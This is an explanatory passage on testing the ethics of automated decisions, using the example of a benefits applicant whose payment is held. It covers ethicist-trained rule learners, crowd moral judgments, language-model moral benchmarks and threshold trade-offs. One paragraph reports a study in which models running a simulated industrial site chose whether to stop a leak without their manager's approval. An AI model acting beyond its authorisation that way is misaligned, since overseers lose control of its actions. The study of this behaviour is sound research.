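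For example, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Accepting his decision scores −2 on harm, −2 on good and +2 on autonomy. Trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1. The ethicists chose to accept his decision, so the scores for trying again are subtracted from the scores for accepting, which gives −4, −4 and +3.

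The dilemma has 18 possible cases on this scale, and the team trained the program on four:

| Why the patient refuses | Better action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief; the antibiotic would save his life | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| False rumours; the drug would only ease some symptoms | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Denies he has cancer; chemotherapy would give him a few more months | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
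| Probably depressed; simple surgery would remove a growth on his face | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program learned from these cases by inductive logic programming, which *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes as learning logical rules from examples and background knowledge. It also received each case in reverse, as an example of a wrong answer. It produced four clauses, each setting minimum differences between actions, and an action is preferable if it satisfies any of them. One clause requires an action to be at least 1 point better on avoiding harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy. Together, the clauses mean that a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

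No set of positive weights fits all the training cases, so decisions can't be made by weighting each duty and adding up the points. In the antibiotic case, 3 points of autonomy have to outweigh 4 points of each of the other two duties, so autonomy must weigh more than the other two together. In the chemotherapy case, every difference is 2 points and the other two duties outweigh autonomy, so autonomy must weigh less than the other two together.

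*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any dilemma, with ethicists supplying the duties as they enter cases. It starts from a principle that counts every action as preferable to every other, then raises the minimum differences until the principle excludes all the reversed cases and still covers the originals. From six cases about when a car should take control from its driver, it learned a principle with five clauses. Roughly, the car should stay in its lane, avoid collisions and injuries, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

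Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions each across four dilemmas. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But about 60% of the questions were training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. The most contested dilemma was about patients refusing treatment.

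Agreement on those questions doesn't guarantee sensible answers elsewhere. Under one clause of the driving principle, keeping the car in its lane better is alone enough to make an action preferable. Under another, preventing injury better is enough. If a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a child, the first clause makes forcing the car back preferable and the second makes letting it swerve preferable, so each action is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases can't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle.

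### The flagged applicant

Suppose that an ethicist scores the office's two options for our applicant on two duties:

| | Avoiding harm | Protecting public money |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment | −2 | +1 |
| Pay now | +1 | −1 |
| Difference (hold minus pay) | −3 | +2 |

Holding is 3 points worse on harm and 2 points better on public money. The office needs a principle to reach a verdict from these differences, and that principle depends on the training cases.

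One panel of ethicists trains the program on the case of a claimant who has savings and whose bank account number appears on thirty other claims. Holding the payment is 1 point worse on harm and 2 points better on money, and the panel agrees that the office should hold it. The program therefore has to rule out paying as the preferable action when it is 2 points worse on money. The smallest change that does this is to require that a preferable action be at most 1 point worse than the alternative at protecting public money. Paying our applicant is also 2 points worse on money, so the office holds her payment.

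Another panel uses the case of a claimant who faces eviction and forgot to sign one page of the form. Holding the payment is 3 points worse than paying on avoiding harm and only 1 point better on money, and the panel agrees that the office should pay. By the same steps, the program learns that an action can be preferable only if it is at most 2 points worse than the alternative on avoiding harm. Holding our applicant's payment is 3 points worse, so the office pays her.

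The panels may not disagree about anything. Everyone on both could accept both answers, and the applicant's result would still depend on which case somebody happened to enter. If the program trains on both cases, it learns both limits and gives no verdict on her, because holding exceeds the limit on harm and paying exceeds the limit on money. Small changes to the scores then decide the matter:

| Scores for our applicant | Harm (hold minus pay) | Money (hold minus pay) | Verdict |
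|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −3 | +2 | None |
| Harm from the wait scored −1 instead of −2 | −2 | +2 | Hold |
| Letter opened, so both options score 0 on money | −3 | 0 | Pay |

An official who has never struggled to pay rent might honestly score the harm from the wait at −1, and the applicant would lose. The letter shows that the applicant is entitled to the money, so paying her puts no public money at risk, and the principle favours paying. But the method can identify what was wrong with the hold only after somebody opens the letter, which the office failed to do.

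### Who supplies the duties and the scores

Anderson and colleagues took the correct answers for MedEthEx from the intuitions of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote on medical decision-making, and of the team's own ethicist. They chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other areas of applied ethics. Benefits offices have no such consensus, and an office that picks its own duties can easily omit an awkward one, such as paying people on time.

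GenEth helps guard against omissions by requiring that cases with identical scores get the same answer. When ethicists want different answers for such cases, they have to add a missing duty or use a finer scale. An evaluator could enter our applicant's case alongside one with the same earnings mismatch but no letter in the file. If the ethicists would pay one applicant and hold the other's payment, the scores omit whether the office already had proof.

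Moral theories conflict with one another, just as single duties do. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that about a quarter of the systems combine theories, and that about half of those rank the theories, usually putting duties above consequences. Ranking settles many conflicts, but somebody still has to justify the order. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) found difficulties with every ethical principle they reviewed and suggested weighing several against one another.

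Anderson and Anderson think that machines shouldn't make decisions that ethicists genuinely disagree about. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that not acting is also a moral choice. In the benefits office, a program that gives no verdict leaves the automatic hold in place.

Recent work has not settled on one theory either. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) continues the single-theory approach with a new logic for Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) is closer to MedEthEx because it derives general rules from five to ten court precedents. Each rule must apply to more than half of the precedents, so one odd case cannot become a rule. However, this also rules out a rule about unopened letters if the problem came up in only one case in ten. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025)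 warns that designers can build in a theory without meaning to. Programs that learn from numerical rewards tend towards consequentialism because the rewards depend on outcomes.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hybrid design that separates moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, a decision module picks the most useful of these, and a guard blocks anything else. A human adviser or a committee corrects the moral module case by case and gives reasons.

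Their example is an AI therapist with a rule to protect private data. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself, and because of the privacy rule the system does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported the danger, and the moral module adds a rule to report danger that outranks the privacy rule. Later a patient sends the same message and asks the system not to intervene. The module also has a rule about following patients' wishes, and nobody has ranked it against the rule about reporting danger. Reporting and not intervening therefore both count as permissible, and the decision module chooses between them.

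Jahn and colleagues see this as a strength, because that module can estimate the real risk to the patient. It would be worrying in a benefits office, because if nobody had ranked hardship against fraud, the part of the system built to catch fraud would decide between them. GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, and a full version and its evaluation are still to come.

### What verification can prove

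Dennis and Fisher distinguish between proving that a program follows its principles and showing that those principles are right. For example, they proved that a robot following Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would break the law about protecting itself only if every alternative broke a higher-priority law, but the same kind of proof would work for a robot with terrible laws.

Dennis and Fisher also describe a smart home program that ruled out evacuating people during a fire at night. Its programmers used the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. The doctrine requires, among other things, that a bad consequence not be the means to a good one. In the example, people can get out only if the lights are on. The programmers had given people's safety a value of +10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights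 use electricity. The program ruled out the evacuation because it depended on a bad consequence, the lights being on. The developers couldn't agree on a solution at first, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a separate, later effect of the lights being on.

A benefits hold has the same problem. Double effect forbids every hold if the evaluator lists "the applicant has no money" as the means of protecting public funds, but it may permit holds if the evaluator lists the applicant's hardship as a side effect of keeping the money. The facts are the same either way, and proving that the program applies the doctrine correctly can't establish which description is right.

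Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, returned to the MedEthEx dilemma with a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. They wrote rules that rated the risk from the severity of her illness and her mental state, then decided whether the robot should accept her refusal, try again later or try again at once. The rules passed every structural check, with no gaps, contradictions, loops or duplicates. But when Dyoub and Lisi compared them with a reference model made with experts in the field, they found that the rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine and one of the experts' rules. After they added both, the model still failed one of two reference tests, scoring 0.64 where the experts required more than 0.70.

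When the benefits office makes a bad hold, a proof can rule out that the software failed to apply the office's principles. The evaluator then has to examine the principles, the scores and the facts somebody entered.

### Micro and macro ethics

Woodgate and Ajmeri distinguish between micro and macro ethics, following Chopra and Singh. Micro ethics is about how a single agent decides, while macro ethics is about governing the whole system of people and software around it, in which people with different values try to promote the outcomes and norms they prefer. Even a smart home that decides when to turn on the heating may have to account for residents who want different things.

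MedEthEx, the rule checker and the scoring of our applicant's two options all belong to micro ethics. One gap in such a test is hard to see from the scores. Holding her payment got +1 for protecting public money, but her application was correct, so the hold protected nothing. The score came from the group of applications that hers resembled. A principle that supports holding her payment also supports holding every other payment with the same scores, and her file doesn't show how many people that affects or who they are.

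Moor adds that people can rightly refuse to hand a decision over to a machine that is competent to make it. A machine might choose someone's next meal well, but she would probably still prefer to choose for herself. Similarly, a favourable score for a hold doesn't give the office the right to impose one.

The test also covers only the options the office has set up, which here are a six-week hold and immediate payment. If an investigator could check her file in two days, that might be better than both, but the test would leave it out.

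## Testing a single decision against people's moral judgments

An evaluator who doubts the ethicists' scores can ask a wider group of people. A decision then passes if people who considered the case would find it acceptable. For our applicant, the evaluator asks whether people who knew about the mismatched earnings, the employer's letter and the six weeks without money would have held her payment.

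Because nobody can survey the public about each of 100,000 applications, researchers collect judgments about some cases and train a model to predict people's judgments about the rest. MedEthEx learned from four cases on which ethicists agreed. Models of public opinion learn from thousands or millions of judgments, mostly from people with no training in ethics, who often disagree.

### The Moral Machine

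One of the largest collections of moral judgments comes from a website about self-driving cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas. In each one, a car whose brakes had failed could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred.

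The groups had one to five characters each, including children, doctors, criminals and pets. The website varied nine features, such as the characters' ages, how many there were and whether they were crossing legally. Because it mixed these features largely at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the others. For example, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones, which means people spared the young in about three choices out of four.

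The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the other six in decreasing order of strength: law-abiding people over law-breakers, high social status over low, healthy weight over overweight, women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving.

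Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. These traits made small differences to the strength of some preferences but didn't reverse any. Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster is mostly Latin America and places with French influence. The preferences for young and high-status characters were weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People from countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

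### Turning judgments into votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the website's data to automate the choice itself. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes, each described by features such as the number of victims and their ages.
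2. Learn a model of each voter. The model gives every feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to score an outcome. The program looks for weights that give higher scores to the outcomes this voter chose, while allowing for some randomness in people's choices.
3. Average the voters' models into one summary model.
4. When a new dilemma comes up, use the summary model to work out how voters would rank the options, then apply a voting rule to pick one.

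Noothigattu and colleagues meant the system only for dilemmas that remain after every technical and legal way out has failed.

The vote in the fourth step affects the decision less than it seems to. Different voting rules can normally pick different winners from the same votes, so somebody would have to defend the choice of rule. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their system avoids this problem. Any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will accept the option with the highest score in the summary model. This holds only because the third step has already replaced the voters with an average.

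Suppose the benefits office surveys 100 people about our applicant. Sixty of them care mostly about public money and forty mostly about harm to applicants. The ethicist in the earlier example scored holding her payment as 2 points better than paying on public money and 3 points worse on harm. Multiplying these differences by each group's weights gives:

| | Weight on public money | Weight on harm | Score for holding minus paying | Choice |
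|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.9 | 0.1 | +1.5 | Hold |
| 40 people | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.5 | Pay |
| Average of all 100 | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.1 | Pay |

In an ordinary vote, the people surveyed would vote 60 to 40 to hold her payment. Under the averaged model, the office pays her, because the forty favour paying more strongly than the sixty favour holding. Someone could defend that result, since strong preferences may deserve more weight. But the office couldn't say that most people agreed with it, and nobody in the survey holds the averaged view that decided the case.

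Although the minority wins in this example, averaging works against minorities over many cases. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a population of two groups, each of which agrees internally, with every kind of case arising equally often. They found that the smaller group wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and that it wins even less often as the groups disagree on more cases. By their formula, the forty people in the table would win about 38% of disputes. A 30% minority would win about 26% if the groups disagreed on half of all cases, and about 13% if they disagreed on five-sixths.

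The problem with averaging gets worse if people exaggerate to pull the average their way. Feffer and colleagues showed that, with two groups, the majority can always choose answers that bring the average exactly to its own view, so either the groups never settle on stable answers or the majority wins every dispute. Taking the median of each weight removes the reason to lie, but in the same two-group setting the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following the view of one randomly chosen voter gives each group its fair share in the long run, but it would be hard to tell an applicant that she can't pay her rent because of which voter the office drew.

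Another option is to keep each group's judgments separate instead of averaging them. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) trains one model for each country in the Moral Machine data and treats each model as a voter over a series of 100 decisions. A benefits office could do the same with one model for claimants and one for everyone else, but it would have to decide how many votes each group gets.

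### Allocating kidneys and asking volunteers

Researchers have also used learned preferences to allocate scarce goods. In a kidney exchange, patients who are incompatible with their own willing donors swap donors. Often several sets of swaps would each help the maximum number of patients, so the program has to break the tie. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare eight simplified types of patient. Freedman's team turned the answers into a weight for each type. Among the tied sets, the program chose the one whose patients had the highest total weight, so public opinion could not reduce the number of people who got a kidney.

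Noothigattu and colleagues object to the weights because they measure how often people prefer one type of patient to another, not how much more that patient's claim matters. Suppose 90% of people would choose a type A patient over a type C, and 75% would choose A over B and B over C. The weights are then 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. One set of swaps helps an A and a C, for a total of 10, and the other helps two Bs, for a total of 6, so the program picks the first. But people may think A's claim is only slightly stronger than B's. If they would value the three types at 3, 2.5 and 1, the program should help the two Bs, whose total would be 5, against 4 for the A and the C.

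The workers also had no particular stake in who got a kidney. WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Lee and colleagues, consulted people closer to the decisions. According to Feffer and colleagues, it helped volunteers at a nonprofit build an algorithm by comparing pairs of options. It combined their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option more points the higher a voter ranks it. With five options, a voter's first choice gets 4 points and the last gets none. This avoids averaging the voters' weights, though people can still gain by misreporting their rankings.

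For the benefits office, the choice of participants could matter as much as the voting rule. People who have lived through a hold know what six weeks without money does to a household, and investigators know what fraud looks like, but both groups also have a stake in the answer.

### Delphi

Delphi, a language model trained to predict moral judgments, accepts any everyday situation that a user can describe in a sentence, whereas the Moral Machine covers one kind of dilemma. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgments that they assembled from four existing datasets. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

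Jiang and colleagues link the method to a proposal that Rawls made in 1951, before his work on rules. Rawls suggested showing many people a variety of moral situations and looking for patterns in their judgments. He later added that principles of justice should correct these patterns where people's beliefs are unjust, an approach called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi learns the patterns but does not correct them in this way.

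On situations from the Norm Bank that weren't in its training data, Delphi matched the annotators' judgments 92.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, matched them 79.5% of the time, and the older GPT-3 60.2%. Part of Delphi's lead probably comes from training on this collection's labels, because GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. The annotators were mostly educated white Americans, and if they share a prejudice, a model that repeats it gets a higher score. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's failures include pervasive biases and poor awareness of other cultures.

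Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, had criticised an earlier version of Delphi and argued that any such model is "unsafe at any accuracy". They complained, among other things, that much of the data came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and that some of the judgments aren't moral ones. One of Delphi's outputs was that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is health advice.

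Talat and colleagues' main objection to Delphi would apply even with perfect data. Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning it records what people think without endorsing it. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that calls an action wrong is making a moral judgment, whatever its developers intended. They see ethics as a continuing debate in which people challenge accepted norms, so an average of today's opinions can't replace it. They add that nobody can hold the model responsible for a bad answer.

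In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues publish the judgments without necessarily endorsing them. That is a reasonable position for researchers, but a benefits office couldn't take it. A prediction such as "most of our annotators would disapprove of this hold" is a description, and people can argue about what to do with it. If the office holds or releases money based on that prediction, it adopts the annotators' view as its own and needs some authority for doing so, which a more accurate prediction doesn't provide.

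### What tests of language models measure

General-purpose language models now answer moral questions without a specially collected set of judgments, which raises the question of what a good answer proves. Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, producing morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) summarise the worry behind this distinction as the "facsimile problem": a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

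Suppose a model recommends paying our applicant. It may have responded to the employer's letter, or to the fact that people who write stories about struggling applicants usually side with them. An evaluator could replace the letter with one in which the employer denies any payroll mistake. If the model recommends payment just as firmly, the original letter probably didn't affect its answer.

Most published tests would miss this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as a crowd's or an expert's. Only 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched. Almost all used descriptions that already picked out the morally relevant facts, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.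 Our applicant's problem was that nobody opened a letter, so a test that mentions the letter in its first paragraph would not check for the office's mistake.

MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) tests reasoning as well as verdicts. For each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, philosophers wrote a rubric of points that a good analysis should cover. Another model marks whether a response covers each point. Leading models covered roughly 60–75% of the rubric points, which seemed disappointing.

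Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers wrote checklists and the models wrote essays, and a sensible essay doesn't mention every possible consideration. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics too, three leading models' rubrics captured 84–89% of what was in the philosophers'. In 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, the models' rubrics included more than twice as many considerations missing from the philosophers' rubrics as the other way round. They also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's requirement that rubrics be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

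This is good evidence that models can list what matters in a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can decide between the items on the list. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86.2% of the philosophers' considerations, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its essays scored 18 points lower than Gemini's. If a small model can do that well, the task can't require much weighing of those considerations. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a reasonable answer. Any competent list about our applicant would include hardship and fraud, and the office would still have to choose between them.

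In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the weighing more directly. Someone who thinks cruelty is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, should also think cruelty is worse than disrespect. This property is called transitivity, and without it no ranking can explain a person's choices. Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short situations, each violating one of seven moral principles, and recorded how likely the model was to call each situation worse. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with the situations in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

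A single ranking fitted the model's choices in 36 of the 60 sets. The model followed the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets. Swapping the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or whether the choices were transitive, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations, but as the second least bad when the order was reversed.

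When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models now had consistent and nearly identical rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, which resembled how most people rank these wrongs. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets, so an evaluator who saw only the averages would credit these models with a moral outlook they never showed in any single set.

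Wasson and colleagues ran every model with its reasoning switched off because they needed the probabilities behind the first word of each answer. Models that reason before answering might do better. The order of moral questions can sway people's answers too.

Libert and colleagues found similar instability when they put nine leading models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without its manager's approval. Each task came in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model was consistent across all three tasks. If a benefits office used such a model, the phrasing of a clerk's note could determine whether an applicant gets money for rent.

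The applicant's language may matter as well. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 13 openly available models with judgments that speakers of six languages made in their own language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. An office that relied on such a model would predict some communities' judgments much better than others'.

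### From what most people think to what the office should do

Better models may fix much of this. But even if a model perfectly predicted what most people would judge, the office would still have to decide whether it should act on that judgment.

The first difficulty is that Awad and colleagues' respondents chose to visit the website, so they probably resemble people who are online and interested in technology more than they resemble their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. A bigger sample doesn't help, because a million answers from people who have never claimed benefits would only give a more precise estimate of what those people think.

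A representative sample could still have unfair preferences. Moral Machine users favoured executives over homeless people. They also strongly favoured the young, whereas a German ethics commission proposed in 2017 that self-driving cars should make no distinction by age or other personal features. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow the public on this, but they expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. In a benefits office, respondents might sympathise more with a widowed mother than with a man just out of prison, even if both filled in the form correctly. A model trained on their answers would make him wait longer for money the office owes him.

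People's reactions to unusual dilemmas may also be poor evidence of what is right. In one series of thought experiments, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Most people think it wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, but the psychologist Joshua Greene found that a majority accept pulling a switch that drops him onto the track through a trapdoor. It is hard to see how a trapdoor could make a moral difference. Philosophers have searched for decades for a principle that explains all these reactions, and some, including Shelly Kagan, now suspect that any principle that fitted them would draw many distinctions that don't matter morally. If so, we should also be careful about relying on reactions to car-crash dilemmas, which are very similar.

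The results also depend on the choices the survey offers. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which participants wanted a self-driving car to stay in its lane and brake, whether or not that led to the best outcome. Visitors to the Moral Machine could not choose this because its cars had no brakes. The site also showed them exactly who would die, information no real car would have.

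This objection has less force against judgments about benefits, because many people have waited for money they needed, while hardly anyone has had to choose whom a trolley kills. The problem of uncertainty remains. If a survey describes our applicant as honest, respondents know something the office didn't. If it gives her score of 0.31 instead, they have to interpret a kind of number that most of them have never used.

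Finally, people may approve of a decision that the office isn't entitled to make. If the law and the file show that our applicant is owed her money, the office still owes it even if most people in a survey would make her wait. Approval of one decision also doesn't automatically extend to the rule behind it, since Chen and Xie's participants judged the engineers who programmed a robot somewhat differently from a repairman at the scene.

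### Using judgments as evidence

An evaluator still has reason to consider what people think. The principles in the previous section also came from people's judgments. MedEthEx relied on the intuitions of a few ethicists, so an evaluator who doesn't ask the public still depends on human opinion, but from fewer people. Awad and colleagues add that ethicists' solutions are no use if the public rejects them and won't use self-driving cars.

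Conitzer and colleagues, whom Noothigattu and colleagues quote, suggest that combining many people's views can also cancel out individuals' odd moral errors. This works only when the errors differ from person to person. A prejudice that most respondents share will remain, so somebody has to check the results against principles such as equal treatment. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, some researchers on self-driving cars favour a "hybrid" method of this kind, which combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgment.

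Surveys are also useful for narrower questions than the final verdict, such as how much harm a wait causes. A one-point change in the score for that harm was enough to decide our applicant's case, and people who have been through such a wait are better placed than most officials to score it. Their answers would improve the test against principles without replacing it.

If the evaluator does ask for a verdict, they should show the full range of answers. An average of 50% approval could mean everyone is unsure, or that half the respondents are certain the hold was right and half are certain it was wrong. The evaluator should also vary the wording and the order of the options, include people who have claimed benefits, and report that group's answers separately.

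For our applicant, the most informative survey would describe her case twice, once with the employer's letter and once without it. If nearly everyone who knows about the letter would pay her, including those who worry most about fraud, the evaluator has strong evidence that the hold was wrong and that the letter is the reason. Without the letter, respondents might well split over whether to make her wait in order to protect public money. Counting them wouldn't settle who is right, but the office would learn that there is a real disagreement it needs to address, and which applicants' money depends on the answer.

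## Judging the rule over everyone it applies to

Even if everyone in that survey agreed that the office should have paid our applicant, the office would still have to pick a threshold for the other 99,999 applications. People can see the effects of that choice only by adding up the cases.

### Two thresholds

Suppose the office is choosing between two thresholds. The higher one is the 0.30 from the earlier example, and the lower one flags more applications:

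| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 2,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Bad claims among them | 700 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Correct applications delayed | 1,300 | 4,000 | 2,700 |
| Share of flags that are right | 35% | 20% | 10% |

The lower threshold finds 300 more bad claims and delays 2,700 more correct ones. For each extra bad claim the office stops, nine people with correct claims wait six weeks each, a total of 54 weeks.

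The lower threshold should be judged by the 3,000 flags it adds, because the office would flag the 2,000 most suspicious applications under either threshold. Only one in ten of the extra flags is right. An official could make the lower threshold look better by citing the rate for all 5,000 flags, which is one in five. Comparisons with chance can also mislead. Since 2% of all applications are bad, even the extra 3,000 flags are five times as accurate as picking applications at random. DWP says its Advances model is about three times as effective as a random sample, but we can't tell from that how many honest people it delays for each fraud it finds.

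The tests in the last two sections can't settle this trade. An evaluator who knows the truth about all 3,000 extra files can easily decide to pay 2,700 and hold 300, but the office can't act on those verdicts because it doesn't know which files are bad when it sets the threshold. An evaluator who knows only what the office knows sees that the average file in this group has a 10% chance of being bad, and must decide whether that justifies a hold. Even for one person, that means deciding how many needless waits are worth accepting to stop one bad claim. Other relevant facts never appear in a single file, such as whether the investigators can get through 5,000 cases in six weeks, or whether the same people get flagged every year.

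We can write the trade as a formula. Let H be the harm of one needless hold, B the benefit of stopping one bad claim, and p the probability that an application is bad. Holding the payment does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H ÷ (H + B).

If stopping a bad claim is worth nine needless holds, the office should hold payments whenever p is above 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 implies that stopping a bad claim is worth only about 2.3 needless holds. An office that chooses a threshold therefore implicitly weighs the harm of waiting against the benefit of stopping a bad claim, even if it has never discussed that harm. The formula assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities and that every hold does the same harm. The second assumption is unlikely to be true when some applicants have savings and others are behind on the rent.

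Our applicant's score of 0.31 is above both thresholds, so she waits whichever one the office picks.

### Putting a price on the trade

Judges who decide on bail face a similar choice between jailing people who would have done nothing wrong if released before trial and releasing people who go on to commit crimes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared American judges' decisions with those of an algorithm that predicts what defendants will do.

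The comparison is difficult because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this by using courts' almost random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so the people whom lenient judges release provide evidence about those whom strict judges jail. In one simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

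If a better model lets a court jail fewer people with no extra crime, the court doesn't have to decide how much jail is justified to prevent a crime. But it still has to choose between the 24.7% cut in crime and the 41.9% cut in jailing, or something in between, and better prediction doesn't settle that choice. The figures also come from a simulation that assumes the algorithm's decisions take effect. According to Liu and colleagues, pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state brought in algorithmic risk assessment, but it is hard to separate the tool's effect from that of wider reforms to prosecution.

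Kleinberg and colleagues took the existing level of jailing or crime as a starting point. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked whether that level could be justified. They read American law as requiring detention to prevent more harm than it causes, with the detainee's suffering counted in full because the law presumes that person innocent. To compare the harms, they asked people to imagine being both the detainee and the victim, and to say, for example, whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be burgled.

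The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and social class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

On those values, jailing someone for a month is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one serious assault. Stevenson and Mayson report that in studies of one widely used risk tool, even people in the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of being rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month each to prevent one violent offence on average, and by the median respondent's estimate that does as much harm as 40 serious assaults. Rearrest figures omit crimes that the police never solve, but the true risk would have to be forty times higher for detention to be worthwhile.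 Stevenson and Mayson leave out public spending and fear in the community, which they expect to add to both sides of the comparison.

A benefits office could borrow the method to estimate the harm of a hold. The method would work less well for the harm of a false claim, because that loss is spread over all taxpayers and nobody experiences it as a personal injury. Even so, the office would be using somebody's actual estimate of the harm, which it may not have now.

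### Better prediction or wider help

An office that dislikes both thresholds might decide to buy a better model. Whether it should depends on what else the money could do. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied this choice for programmes that use predictions to ration something useful. For example, over half of American public schools use software to predict which students will drop out, in order to direct limited counselling to those students. A school could spend more on the predictions or on counsellors.

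Perdomo defines the "prediction-access ratio" as the gain from a small increase in access divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. In the simplest model, where people's benefits follow a bell curve, the ratio is γ ÷ α. Here α is the share of people the programme can help, and γ is the square root of the share of the variation in benefits that the predictor explains.

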